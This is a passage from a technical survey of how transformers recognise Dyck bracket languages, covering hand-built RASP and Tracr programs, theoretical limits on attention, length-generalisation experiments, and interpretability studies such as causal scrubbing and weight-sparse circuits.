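The balance at a position is the number of openers so far minus the number of closers so far. In the Dyck-1 program by Weiss and colleagues, a prefix gets the label F if the balance has ever been negative, because no later bracket can supply an opener for a closer that has already gone by. Otherwise the label is T if the balance is zero and P if it is positive, since adding closers would then complete the string. For "()())" the values are:

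| | ( | ) | ( | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openers so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Closers so far | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Balance | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Label | P | T | P | T | F |

The current balance determines all five labels here. If a sixth bracket makes the string "()())(", the balance returns to 0, but the label must stay F because the balance was negative earlier. The program uses a second attention layer to detect this. In that layer, each position attends equally to itself and all earlier positions, and averages a marker that is 1 wherever the balance was negative. At the sixth position the average is 1/6, and any value above zero means F.

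The program multiplies each average by the number of tokens so far to get whole counts, but a transformer can skip this step. If a head copies +1 from each opener and −1 from each closer, it returns the balance divided by the number of tokens so far, which has the same sign as the balance.

Running counts need less precision than the BOS method, but here that advantage depends on the MLP layer writing a clean 0 or 1 as the marker. If the layer passes on the size of the negative value instead, a balance of −1 at the 99th token contributes only 1/99, and the second head divides that by 100, which reduces the signal of the violation to 1/9,900.

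The same check is easy to write in Yang and Chiang's C-RASP, the language of running counts described earlier. A string is in Dyck-1 if it has equal numbers of openers and closers and the number of positions where closers outnumber openers is zero. Their theorem implies that a softmax transformer can check Dyck-1 exactly at any length.

### Several types, each with its own total

For Shuffle-Dyck, a transformer runs the same check separately for each type. On "([)]" the balances are:

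| | ( | [ | ) | ] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round balance | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Square balance | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neither balance is ever negative and both end at zero, so the string passes. In the string "])[(", both balances also end at zero, but it fails at the first bracket, where the square balance is −1.

*On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal, 2020) gives a hand-constructed transformer for this task, which Weiss and colleagues later expressed as a RASP program. The transformer uses two numbers for each bracket type, +1 and −1 for an opener and −1 and +1 for a closer. A head that attends equally to all tokens so far then returns the balance divided by the number of tokens, and the negative of that value. The MLP layer replaces negative values with zero, so the first number in a pair is positive only if openers outnumber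 closers, and the second only if closers outnumber openers. After "([)", the round pair is (0, 0) and the square pair is (1/3, 0). A second layer checks that the second number of every pair stayed at zero throughout and that all the numbers are zero at the end.

With k bracket types, the construction needs vectors of 2k numbers. The bits needed for each number grow only with the logarithm of the input length, because the fractions are never smaller than 1 divided by that length.

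For two bracket types, the RASP version takes two layers and three heads. One head in the first layer computes all four running fractions, two for openers and two for closers. If the model already has the input length, the second layer needs only two heads. One checks for a negative balance at any position, and the other reads the balances at the last position.

Shuffle-Dyck is a counter language, meaning that a machine with a fixed number of counters can recognise it. The counters store how many brackets of each type are open, but not the order in which they opened. *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2025) uses Shuffle-Dyck as a counter language, with two, four and six bracket types.

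### The compiled program named dyck-n

The dyck-n program that Lindner and colleagues list for Tracr is, as noted earlier, a Shuffle-Dyck checker. It takes a list of bracket pairs and goes through these steps:

- It computes the running balance of each pair, as a fraction of the tokens so far.
- It marks every position where at least one balance is negative, and averages the marks over the whole input.
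- It checks at the last position whether all the balances are zero.
- It accepts the string if they are and no position had a mark.

The program never compares a closing bracket with an opening one. Given the pairs "()" and "[]", it computes the two rows of balances in the table above and accepts "([)]". The compiled example in the paper uses round and curly brackets, so it accepts "({)}" for the same reason. Recovering the program's mechanism therefore shows that an interpretability tool can find running totals, but not whether it could find a mechanism that matches brackets.

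Shuffle-Dyck and Dyck-2 differ more than this short example suggests. Among strings of 20 brackets of two types, 987,369,656 are in Shuffle-Dyck and only 17,199,104 are in Dyck-2. About 98 percent of the strings that dyck-n accepts at that length therefore contain a mismatched pair. Random testing would show little of this difference, because a correct Dyck-2 checker and dyck-n both reject almost every string and disagree on only about 9 in 10,000. A test set has to deliberately include crossed pairs such as "([)]" to tell them apart.

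Lindner and colleagues report that they could compile programs for all the tasks in the RASP paper, but the program they print does not support this claim for Dyck-2. This may be partly because the matching program joins several selections with "and", which Tracr does not allow. Compiling it would first require the inefficient workaround described for sorting.

### Finding the opener for each closer

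The Dyck-n program by Weiss and colleagues starts with a single balance that ignores bracket types. This balance is also the nesting depth. A closer reduces the depth by one, so the program adds 1 back at each closer to give it the same depth as its opener. It then numbers the brackets at each adjusted depth from left to right, using `selector_width` to count how many brackets at that depth have appeared so far. For "(())()" this gives:

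| | ( | ( | ) | ) | ( | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Balance | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Adjusted depth | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Depth index | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Position of its opener | – | – | 1 | 0 | – | 4 |

Each closer selects the opener that has the same adjusted depth and a depth index one lower than its own. The last closer has adjusted depth 1 and depth index 4, so it selects the opener at position 4, which has adjusted depth 1 and depth index 3.

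This rule works because openers and closers alternate at every depth as long as the balance never drops below zero. For example, after an opener at depth 1, the string cannot have another opener at depth 1 until a closer, also at adjusted depth 1, brings the balance back to 0. A closer's opener is therefore always the nearest earlier bracket at the same depth.

Weiss and colleagues print 3 as the last depth index in this example, which contradicts their rule. Four brackets have adjusted depth 1, so the last must have index 4. If its index were 3, its opener would need index 2, but the only bracket at that depth with index 2 is the closer at position 3.

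Once a closer has selected its opener, a head copies the opener's type to the closer's position, and the MLP layer checks whether the two form a valid pair. For the input "([)]", the adjusted depths are 1, 2, 2, 1. The ")" therefore selects the "[", the types differ, and the program returns F from that point on. A final attention step carries any mismatch or negative balance forward to all later positions, as in the Dyck-1 program. Adding more bracket types lengthens the list of valid pairs but requires no extra layers or heads.

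The printed program numbers every token at a given depth, so it can fail on strings that contain a neutral token as well as brackets, as Weiss and colleagues' training strings did. In "(a)", all three tokens have adjusted depth 1, so their indices are 1, 2 and 3. To match the closer, the program looks for an opener with index 2, finds none, and wrongly returns F. Numbering only the brackets would fix this.

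The full program has four layers, which compute the depth, number the brackets, fetch the openers and check for earlier errors. The numbering is needed only because a RASP selection cannot specify the latest opener. At the "]" in "()[]", both openers have the right depth, so selecting by depth alone would average their types.

Select-best, which keeps only the highest-scoring position in a selection, solves this if the score is the position number. The numbering step is then unnecessary, which reduces the program to three layers. Neutral tokens are also no longer a problem, because they are not openers.

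### Why attending to one position is not enough

An early theorem seems to rule out even the Dyck-1 program. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that no transformer with hard attention and a fixed number of layers and heads can recognise Dyck-1 at every length. Hard attention here means that each head reads only the highest-scoring position, or only one such position if several tie.

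The proof uses this narrow view to hide most of the input from the model. Fixing a few well-chosen brackets so that they get the highest scores makes the heads attend to those brackets and ignore nearly all the others. Hahn shows that fixing a small share of the input is enough to do this to one layer, then repeats the argument for the next. The model's final output therefore depends on a constant number of brackets, however long the input is.

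To apply this to Dyck-1, Hahn also sets the first fifth of the string to openers and the last fifth to closers. The remaining free brackets can still make the string balanced or unbalanced, but most of them don't affect the transformer's output. If the string is long enough, the transformer must therefore give the same output for a balanced input and an unbalanced one.

RASP's yes-or-no selections differ from the hard attention in Hahn's theorem because a RASP head averages all the positions it selects. If it selects a hundred positions, every bracket among them affects the result. The construction by Bhattamishra and colleagues relies on this averaging, and Hahn's theorem does not cover it.

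Hahn also proved a weaker limit for softmax attention. Changing any one input token except the last changes the final vector by at most an amount proportional to 1/n, where n is the input length. In Dyck-2, however, changing one opener from "(" to "[" can change which closer must come next. On long inputs, the final vectors are nearly the same in both cases, so the model must predict nearly the same probabilities. Its cross-entropy, the usual training loss for predicting the next token, therefore stays above the best possible value by a fixed amount. The theorem does not rule out perfect accuracy, because a tiny difference in probability can be enough to rank the correct closer first.

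Even this weaker limit depends on no component amplifying small differences too strongly, and layer normalisation can do so. For example, it turns both (1/100, −1/100) and (1/10, −1/10) into (1, −1). Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, used layer normalisation to bring the cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero on two other tasks from this debate: deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s, and deciding whether it starts with a 1.

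### Matching with a limit on depth

Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) showed in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* that hard attention can handle Dyck-k, with any number k of bracket types, if nesting never goes deeper than a fixed limit D. They limited the depth because sentences in natural language rarely contain more than three levels of nested clauses.

Their first construction removes matched pairs from the inside out. In each layer, every bracket attends to the nearest unmatched bracket on each side. The layer compares an opener with the one to its right and a closer with the one to its left. On "[()]", the first layer pairs the "(" with the ")". The "[" stays unmatched because the next bracket to its right is another opener. The second layer skips the matched pair and pairs the "[" with the "]". D layers can remove D levels of nesting, and one more layer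 checks whether any bracket is mismatched or left over.

Hahn's proof does not work when nesting is limited to three levels, because it begins by filling a fifth of the string with openers. Four openers in a row exceed the limit and make the string invalid, so the remaining brackets do not affect the correct answer.

Yao and colleagues also built a softmax version that predicts which brackets may come next. It needs two layers for any D. The first computes the depth, and the second finds the most recent unclosed opening bracket, whose type determines the only closing bracket allowed.

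To compare depths with a dot product, the model first has to turn them into directions. A head that attends equally to all tokens so far returns the depth d divided by their number. From this, the MLP layer can compute two numbers in the ratio d to D + 2 − d. With D = 3 and a depth of 2, they are 0.2 and 0.3 at the tenth token and 0.02 and 0.03 at the hundredth. Layer normalisation rescales both pairs to the same vector, which removes the effect of position. The result is a point on a circle at the angle

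$$\theta(d) = \arctan\frac{d}{D+2-d}$$

Two of these points have a dot product of 1 if the depths are equal and less than 1 − 1/(10D²) if they differ. The second layer's score for attending from position i to position j is

$$20D^2\,(v_i \cdot v_j) + \frac{j}{n} + 2\,o_j$$

where v is the depth vector and o is 1 for an opener and 0 for a closer. A difference in depth costs more than 2 points, a closer loses 2, and the position term adds at most 1. The highest score therefore goes to an opener at the right depth, and the position term favours the latest one. This is select-best written as an attention score.

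The model needs a third layer to recognise the language. For each closing bracket, it uses the depth just before that bracket, which equals the adjusted depth in the RASP program, to find an opening bracket, and then compares the two brackets' types. The last layer gathers the errors. The model then has the same three stages as the select-best program.

The constructions make different assumptions:

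| Construction | Language | Layers | Width per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattamishra and colleagues, equal attention | Shuffle-Dyck with k types | 2 | 2k |
| Yao and colleagues, hard attention | Dyck-k up to depth D | D + 1 | proportional to log k |
| Yao and colleagues, softmax, next bracket | Dyck-k up to depth D | 2 | proportional to log k |
| Yao and colleagues, softmax, recognition | Dyck-k up to depth D | 3 | proportional to log k |
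| Yao and colleagues, softmax, next bracket | Dyck-k of any depth, with input length supplied | 2 | proportional to log k |

In all five, the number of bits needed per value grows with log n. For hard attention, Yao and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable even at a depth limit of two, because a model with fewer bits could not give every position a distinct value. The width grows so slowly because the model can write the bracket type in binary, which takes seven numbers for 128 types.

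A recurrent network reads the input one token at a time and keeps only a fixed memory. For the same task, it needs memory proportional to D log k, because it has to store every bracket that is still open. A transformer can look back at the openers in the input instead, but it needs more precise numbers on longer inputs and does more computation.

The last row of the table bears on a claim by Weiss and colleagues that their RASP program shows "for the first time" that transformers can fully recognise Dyck-k for all k. They describe the construction by Yao and colleagues as handling a simplified language. An appendix by Yao and colleagues extends that construction to unlimited depth, but only for predicting the next bracket and with the input length as an extra input. The RASP program does output a verdict for every prefix, but Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show how wide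 a real transformer would have to be.

### Precision and position in practice

Ordinary number formats can be too coarse even when the required precision grows only with log n. With D = 10 and an input of 1,000 tokens, the scores in the softmax construction reach about 2,000, while the position term differs by only 0.001 between neighbouring positions. Near 2,000, 32-bit numbers are about 0.0001 apart, which is enough to separate the positions. BF16 numbers are 8 apart, so rounding the score would erase both the position term and the bonus for openers.

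The version for unlimited depth divides the position by n³ instead of n. Its scores are near 22, and at 1,000 tokens those of neighbouring positions differ by a billionth. Even 32-bit floating-point numbers near 22 are about 2 millionths apart, so the construction as written would fail on inputs of ordinary length.

Softmax adds another difficulty because it must turn small score differences into a clear choice. In "()[]", the two openers at depth 1 are two positions apart, so in an input of 1,000 tokens their scores differ by 0.002. To put 99 percent of the attention on the later one, the model would have to multiply the scores by about 2,300.

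Keeping a running balance requires no position information beyond causal attention, because averaging over the tokens so far does not depend on their order, whereas matching requires a way to tell which opener came last. Experiments on length generalisation are consistent with this difference. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained models on Shuffle-Dyck strings of up to 50 brackets, with two bracket types, and scored whether the models predicted every set of valid next brackets correctly. On strings of 101 to 150 brackets, models with causal attention and no other position information scored 93.0 percent. The score fell to 63.3 percent with a standard encoding of absolute position and to 3.8 percent with an encoding of relative position.

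Yao and colleagues trained models on Dyck strings with eight types of bracket and a maximum nesting depth of ten. The training strings had up to 700 tokens, and the test strings had 701 to 1,400. Models that received each token's position as a single number, divided by a fixed 6,000, stayed near perfect on the longer strings, while models with learned position vectors or the usual sine and cosine encoding did not. The choice of position encoding can therefore decide whether a trained checker generalises to longer strings, even when it has enough layers and heads for the task.

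These experiments measure behaviour, but some trained models also have attention patterns similar to those in the constructions. *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (2020) reports models that attend to the correct earlier opening bracket.

### Testing the predicted number of layers

Weiss and colleagues included both Dyck tasks in the training test described earlier, in which they compared transformers of the predicted size with smaller ones. The average accuracies were:

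| Task | Predicted size | At predicted size | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, twice the heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 2 layers, 1 head | 99.3% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
| Dyck-2 | 3 layers, 1 head | 99.7% | 98.8% | 94.1% |

Removing a layer lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on Dyck-1 and 0.9 points on Dyck-2. The error rate rose about fourfold on both, so the layer may well help, but such small drops in accuracy are weak evidence that it is needed.

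The last column shows how much training alone can affect the results. Its models had twice as many heads and vectors twice as wide as those in the previous column, so they could represent anything the smaller models could. Yet they scored 4.7 points lower on Dyck-2, so training must have found worse solutions for them. This drop was about five times as large as the drop from removing a layer. Each figure is an average of only four runs, and Weiss and colleagues do not report how much the runs varied.

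The test strings may also have rarely required the last layer, which in both programs detects violations at earlier positions. A one-layer Dyck-1 model that used only the current balance would label every legal prefix correctly, and would mislabel an illegal one only once the balance was no longer negative, as in "())(". Similarly, a two-layer Dyck-2 model could check each closer against its opener and miss only the errors made at earlier positions.

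Weiss and colleagues' strings are biased towards legal prefixes, which makes such recoveries less common. On uniformly random strings of 100 round brackets, the balance-only rule would give the wrong label at the last position 46 percent of the time. The smaller models' accuracy therefore depends heavily on how the strings continue after the first violation, and the paper does not describe this continuation. A more informative test would measure accuracy only at positions where an earlier violation has made the prefix illegal but the current bracket and balance look normal.

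## What trained bracket models reveal, and what inspection misses

Researchers have studied attention in transformers to learn how they match brackets, since accuracy on bracket strings does not show this. A textbook bracket checker uses a stack, a list that grows and shrinks at one end. It puts each opening bracket on top and removes the top one at each closing bracket. The bracket then on top determines which closing bracket may come next. After "([]" the stack holds only "(", so the only closing bracket that can come next is ")". If a transformer works similarly, some head at the "]" should attend to the "(".

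### Attention that looks like a stack

*How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, by Javid Ebrahimi, Dhruv Gelda and Wei Zhang, reports this pattern. They trained transformers with two layers, four heads and vectors of 256 numbers on 32,000 balanced strings of up to 50 brackets. At every position the model had to predict the full set of brackets that could come next, and a string counted as correct only if every set was right. Some models had a start symbol, which plays the part of the BOS token, and others did not. On strings longer than those in training, they got these percentages right:

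| Bracket types | 76–100 brackets, no start symbol | 76–100 brackets, start symbol | 102–126 brackets, no start symbol | 102–126 brackets, start symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 98.9 | 100 |
| 2 | 14.5 | 93.3 | 0.0 | 58.8 |
| 3 | 32.6 | 93.2 | 5.5 | 66.9 |
| 4 | 42.9 | 93.8 | 9.1 | 72.4 |

When no bracket is open, an attention head can attend to the start symbol, which acts much like the bottom of an empty stack. With one bracket type, the start symbol hardly matters because the model only has to track a running balance.

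Ebrahimi and colleagues also measured how closely the attention followed a stack. A string passed if, at its closing brackets, at least one second-layer head attended most to the last unmatched opening bracket. They excluded closing brackets that left nothing open. In the models with a start symbol, every string of a length seen in training passed. On longer strings, the share that passed fell along with accuracy (correlation of about 0.9 or more).

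That correlation is weak evidence that the pattern produces the right answers, since both quantities could fall with length for separate reasons. In the same experiment, the two-type models without a start symbol were close to perfectly accurate on strings of 40 to 50 brackets, yet almost none of their attention patterns passed the test, so they must have solved those strings in some other way. These models failed on longer strings, so a model might still need stack-like attention to generalise.

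### Matching brackets with flat attention

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, show that it does not. By "myopic" they mean methods that examine one component of a model at a time. Their task is to predict the next bracket in a bounded-depth Dyck language with k bracket types and at most D levels of nesting. Their main theorem concerns a two-layer transformer with a "minimal first layer", which gives the second layer only each bracket's type and depth. This restriction rules out many possible models, so if it still allows a wide range of solutions, an unrestricted model has at least as many.

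One of these solutions uses completely flat attention. The second layer's OV matrix gives every combination of bracket type and depth its own dimension. An opener adds 1 to its dimension, and the closer that matches it subtracts 1 from the same dimension. After "[([]()" the sums are:

| Dimension | Contributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| "[" at depth 1 | +1 | 1 |
| "(" at depth 2 | +1 | 1 |
| "[" at depth 3 | +1 − 1 | 0 |
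| "(" at depth 3 | +1 − 1 | 0 |

Matched pairs cancel, so only the open brackets remain. The current depth is 2 and the entry at that depth is "(", so the MLP layer can predict that the next closing bracket must be ")". This is the inventory method from the histogram task, with one entry for each combination of bracket type and depth instead of one for each letter. Averaging shrinks these sums as the string grows, but layer normalisation restores their scale.

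The first layer can also compute the depth with uniform attention, as in the running-balance programs. Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention can generate bounded-depth Dyck strings of any length, using only a causal mask and a start token for information about position. Models they trained with attention fixed to be uniform reached over 99 percent accuracy.

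With flat attention, the MLP layer has to find the deepest open bracket by itself. The MLP in the proof has six internal layers, and its width grows with k²D². The method also depends on the depth limit, because each further level of nesting needs more dimensions.

### The balance condition

Flat attention is only one member of a large family. Let s(q, x) be the score a head gives to bracket x when it attends from bracket q. For an opener o and its matching closer c, the balance condition is

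$$s(q,o) - s(q,c) = a$$

for every closing bracket q that leaves at least one bracket open. The number a may differ from one kind of pair to another, but it must not depend on q. The head then always gives the opener $e^a$ times as much attention as its closer. The OV matrix can compensate by writing the closer's vector as

$$v_c = -e^{a}\,v_o$$

so that the two contributions add up to zero. If the opener gets three times as much attention as its closer, for example, the closer's vector has to be three times as long and point the opposite way.

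The condition relates only the opening and closing brackets of a matched pair, so a head may attend more to round brackets than to square ones, or more to shallow brackets than to deep ones, and the model can still predict every next bracket correctly. A plot of the head's attention would show a pattern, but that pattern need not be related to matching.

Wen and colleagues also prove that, within their setting, a perfect model has to satisfy the condition. The argument resembles the pumping lemma, a standard tool in formal language theory that repeats part of a string. Take any prefix that leaves a bracket open and insert the same matched pair β times. The correct next closer stays the same. If each pair leaves a residue r in the head's output, the total is

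$$v + \beta r$$

where v comes from the rest of the prefix. Layer normalisation keeps only the direction of this sum, and as β grows the direction approaches that of r, which carries no information about the open bracket. Suppose the open bracket contributes a vector of length 1 and each pair leaves a residue of length 0.01. After 100 pairs the residue is as large as the signal, and after 10,000 it is a hundred times larger. A model that is right at every length can therefore have no residue at all.

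The proof assumes a minimal first layer and an OV matrix through which every bracket contributes something. Conversely, the condition is enough for perfect prediction if the first layer's vectors are linearly independent and the MLP is large enough.

No trained model is perfect at every length, so Wen and colleagues add an approximate version, in which the permitted residue shrinks in proportion to 1/N for strings of length N. Its assumptions are very demanding. The model's average squared error must be below

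$$\left(\frac{q(1-q)}{k^2}\right)^{N}\varepsilon$$

where q is here the probability that the next bracket is an opener and ε is a small number. With two bracket types, q = 0.5 and N = 40, the factor in front of ε is about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁹. The bound has to be this small because the proof needs good predictions even on the rarest strings. Ordinary training cannot come near it, so the theorem does not establish that trained models are balanced.

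The balance condition does help improve models. Wen and colleagues penalized models during training when adding a group of matched brackets to the front of a string changed their predictions. These models came closer to meeting the condition and were more accurate on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. On complete strings, models that violated the condition more tended to be less accurate on long inputs. This correlation disappeared on unfinished strings, although the penalty still improved accuracy there.

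### How much attention varies between training runs

The theorem shows that other solutions exist, but training might still favour the stack-like one. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one attention head per layer and vectors of 50 numbers. The training strings had fewer than 28 brackets, of two types, nested at most four levels deep. On similar strings, all the models predicted at least 97 percent of closing brackets correctly, but most of their second-layer attention patterns were not stack-like. The patterns varied with the random starting weights, the position encoding and the learning rate.

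To put a number on this, the researchers compared the attention matrices A and B of two models on the same string:

$$\text{variation} = \sum_{i,j}\,(A_{ij} - B_{ij})^2$$

They averaged this over models with different starting weights. The complete string was "]](((())))", on which two random attention patterns differ by 2.85 on average.

| Model | Complete string | Unfinished strings |
|---|---|---|
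| Standard, position given as a number | 2.20 | 11.92 |
| Standard, no position encoding | 2.27 | 14.51 |
| Minimal first layer | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The scores of 2.20 and 2.27 are close to the random value, which the paper takes to show that different runs learn very different attention. But random patterns spread their attention widely, so they never differ by much in this measure. If two heads put all their attention on different positions in one row, that row alone adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the score. A score of 2.20 could therefore come from complete disagreement in one of sixteen rows. Heads that disagreed completely in every row would score around 30.

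The figures for unfinished strings are much stronger evidence. They are equivalent to about six or seven rows of complete disagreement, and the cause is that some models attend mostly to the current position and others mostly to the beginning. In three-layer models with a slightly different architecture, the third layer's variation on strings of 19 brackets was between 23.6 and 25.7, compared with a random value of 3.33.

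Models with a minimal first layer varied little between runs, although the balance theorem allows them many solutions. Having many possible solutions therefore does not by itself mean that training will lead to different ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that fixing the first layer narrows the range of solutions that training reaches. Changing how that layer encodes bracket type and depth did produce visibly different patterns.

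### What one component can hide

An attention pattern can also be easy to describe but irrelevant to the task. Wen and colleagues trained transformers to copy a bracket string unchanged. In a one-layer model with over 90 percent accuracy, the attention head seemed to attend only to closing brackets. This pattern does not help the model copy opening brackets, but the model did not need the head for that, because the residual stream already carries each token to the output at its own position.

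Looking at weights instead of attention does not remove the problem. As the histogram task showed, two heads with the same QK matrix can copy different things. Wen and colleagues prove a far more general result about pruning, which here means setting individual weights to zero. If a transformer with 4L layers and random weights is wide enough, then with high probability pruning can make it compute almost the same function as a given target transformer with L layers.

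In the proof, some of the pruned layers carry out the target's computation, and the others, which can be anywhere in the stack, pass their input along almost unchanged. For any chosen weight matrix, one can therefore prune the large network into two models that share that matrix but compute different functions, so nobody could tell them apart by studying that matrix alone. The result does not show that computations in trained models are hidden in this way, because the proof starts from random weights and shows only that suitable prunings exist.

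Wen and colleagues point to two earlier studies of language models in which removing heads to see which ones matter gave seemingly opposite results. In one, researchers disabled one head at a time and left the others fixed, and the most important heads were usually hard to interpret. In the other, researchers pruned heads while the rest of the model continued to train, and most of the remaining heads had recognisable functions. The second procedure lets the remaining heads adapt, so its results may no longer describe the original model.

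These results show that an accurate bracket model need not have stack-like attention, and that a head's attention or a single matrix is not enough to identify the algorithm. Yao and colleagues did construct a model by hand that uses a stack-like pattern, and the models with four heads and a start symbol appear to have learned that pattern. The training strings may partly explain why some models learn it and others don't. With two bracket types and four levels, an inventory needs only eight entries, whereas a string of 50 brackets with no depth limit can nest 25 levels deep and would need 50 entries. Neither study tested whether deeper nesting makes stack-like attention more likely.

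The flat-attention solution is easy to understand when you consider its parts together. Its OV matrix writes openers and closers in opposite directions, and its MLP layer reads what remains after they cancel. Wen and colleagues say that their results do not conflict with work that traces whole circuits.

### Testing an explanation by swapping activations

An explanation of a whole model needs a test that does not depend on how natural its parts look. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had already proposed one in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). It tried the method on a transformer trained to decide whether a string of up to 40 round brackets is balanced. The model has three layers with two heads each, uses bidirectional attention and reads its answer from a BOS token. It classified 99.99 percent of randomly generated strings correctly.

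The researchers' hypothesis was close to the Dyck-1 program, except that the model works from right to left. At each position it computes the share of openers among the brackets from there to the end. A balanced string has a share of exactly 1/2 at the first bracket and never more than 1/2 at any later one. For "())(" the shares are:

| | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of openers from here to the end | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

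The totals are equal, but the last bracket is an opener that nothing closes, so the string is not balanced.

In the hypothesis, a first-layer head computes these shares. It attends about equally to the current position and everything after it, and its OV matrix writes openers and closers in opposite directions. We would learn almost nothing about brackets from its attention pattern alone, as Wen and colleagues warn. The MLP layers turn the shares into yes-or-no results. Two later heads, the count heads, carry the result of the equal-totals test to the BOS position. A third head, the violation head, checks whether any position has a share above 1/2.

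Causal scrubbing turns this into a prediction about what one can change without affecting the answer. If the count heads carry only whether the totals are equal, their output on one string should be interchangeable with their output on any other string that gives the same result. Take the balanced string "(())". The test might proceed as follows:

- Replace the output of the count heads with what they produce on "())(", which has equal totals.
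- Replace the output of the violation head with what it produces on "()))", where no share exceeds 1/2.
- Take everything that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant from a random string.

Neither replacement string is balanced, but each shares with "(())" the one property that matters for its heads. If the hypothesis is correct, the model should still output "balanced".

Redwood Research repeated this for 2,000 inputs and measured the loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. The unaltered model had a loss of 0.0003. When the researchers shuffled the model's outputs among the inputs, the loss was 4.30. The "loss recovered" places each hypothesis between these two values:

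| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Count heads carry equal totals, violation head carries the other test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| 2. As 1, but count heads also check that the first bracket is an opener | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| 3. As 2, with the count heads relying on the first-layer head | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| 4. As 2, with the violation head gathering a separate result from each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
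| 5. As 4, with a corrected formula for the shares | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| 6. Detailed accounts of both sets of heads together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

The explanation becomes less accurate as it gets more detailed. It describes the broad division of labour well, but its account of how each head gets its information is incomplete.

### What the scores can and cannot detect

The first hypothesis was wrong because it omitted that the count heads also respond when a string begins with a closing bracket, as in ")(()", even though the totals are equal. The researchers knew this from earlier work on the model, and including it raised the score from 88 to 93 percent. They could not have detected the omission from the 88 percent score alone, because most strings that pass one version of the test also pass the other, so swapping among them has little effect.

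The third hypothesis is that the count heads depend on the first-layer head. The model recovered 88 percent of the loss under this hypothesis, but it still recovered 84 percent when the researchers fed the paths between these heads the first-layer head's output from a random string. Only four of the 88 points therefore depended on what that head was supposed to contribute.

The violation head posed the opposite problem, because small errors added up. To test the fourth hypothesis, the researchers drew the head's input at each position from a different string. The head reacts to any sign of a violation, and at least one of up to 40 separate draws is likely to contain one. The altered model classified too many strings as unbalanced, and its loss on balanced strings rose to 3.61. This happened partly because the first-layer head also gives some attention to earlier brackets, which the corrected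 formula in the fifth hypothesis takes into account.

A score can also rise for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis's accuracy. The researchers made the fourth hypothesis more specific by splitting each position's input into several parts and drawing each part from a different string. A more specific hypothesis should be harder to satisfy, but recovery rose from 77 to 84 percent because mixing several strings diluted the stray signs of a violation. The researchers did not count this as a success, and suggested letting an adversary choose among the swaps that a hypothesis permits, so that a favourable choice could not hide an error.

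The baseline makes the percentages look better than they are. Only 26 percent of the test strings were balanced, so a model that always gave a 26 percent chance of balance would have a loss of 0.573. The fourth, fifth and sixth hypotheses all have a higher loss. Redwood Research's team later acknowledged that the original results should have included this comparison. They argued that the explanations still captured something real, because the altered models remained very confident and the loss heavily penalizes confident errors. The accuracies give this argument some support, since the last hypothesis reached 82 percent, while always answering "unbalanced" would give 74 percent.

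In principle, causal scrubbing answers the objection to myopic methods, because it tests a claim about how all the parts of a model produce its answer. But someone has to propose the explanation first, and the data must contain strings that distinguish the explanation from its closest alternatives. Random bracket strings seldom do.

### A nesting circuit in a model trained on code

Another response is to train models whose parts are easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by forcing most weights to be exactly zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in their sparsest models. They trained the models on Python code, then searched for the smallest set of components that could perform each of twenty simple tasks with every other component's activation fixed at its average. These circuits were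 about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same training loss.

In one task the model has to close a Python list with "]" if it is flat and "]]" if it is nested. The circuit works in three steps:

- The token "[" writes to three dimensions of the residual stream, which act as bracket detectors.
- A head in layer 2 attends about equally to all tokens so far and averages the detectors. It writes the result, which the paper calls the list depth, to a single dimension.
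- A head in layer 4 turns this value into a yes-or-no decision. If the value is high enough, the head writes a signal that favours "]]". Otherwise its attention goes to a sink, a learned term that absorbs attention much as the BOS token can.

The simplified circuit has seven nodes and four connections. Its middle step is the same average used to compute the fraction of "x" in a string, so its mistakes are predictable.

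Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A flat list with one "[" among ten tokens has an average of 0.10, and a nested list with two has an average of 0.20, so the model closes both correctly. If the nested list grows to twenty tokens without another "[", its average falls to 0.10 and the model should treat it as flat. If a six-token comment with two unmatched "[" comes before the flat list, the average rises to 3/16, or about 0.19, and the model should treat the list as nested.

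Gao and colleagues found both kinds of error. Unmatched brackets in a code comment made the model close a flat list with "]]". Very long nested lists made it predict "]" instead of "]]", and these errors tracked the falling value in the depth dimension. The long-list test used the complete model, so extracting the circuit did not cause the weakness. Similarly capable dense models made the same mistake on long lists, which suggests that they also rely on an average, though they could make the same errors using a different circuit.

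These predictions are better evidence for the explanation than its neatness, because they concern inputs the researchers had not used to find the circuit. They also show that "nesting depth" overstates what the circuit computes. As described, it counts openers without subtracting closers, so lists that closed earlier in the file should also raise its value. The paper does not report testing this case.

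Length does not cause errors in the Dyck-1 program, because the program uses only the sign of its running average. A program that had to distinguish one opener from two could compare the average with the start token's share, as the running-count programs do. The trained model did not need this correction on lists of ordinary length.

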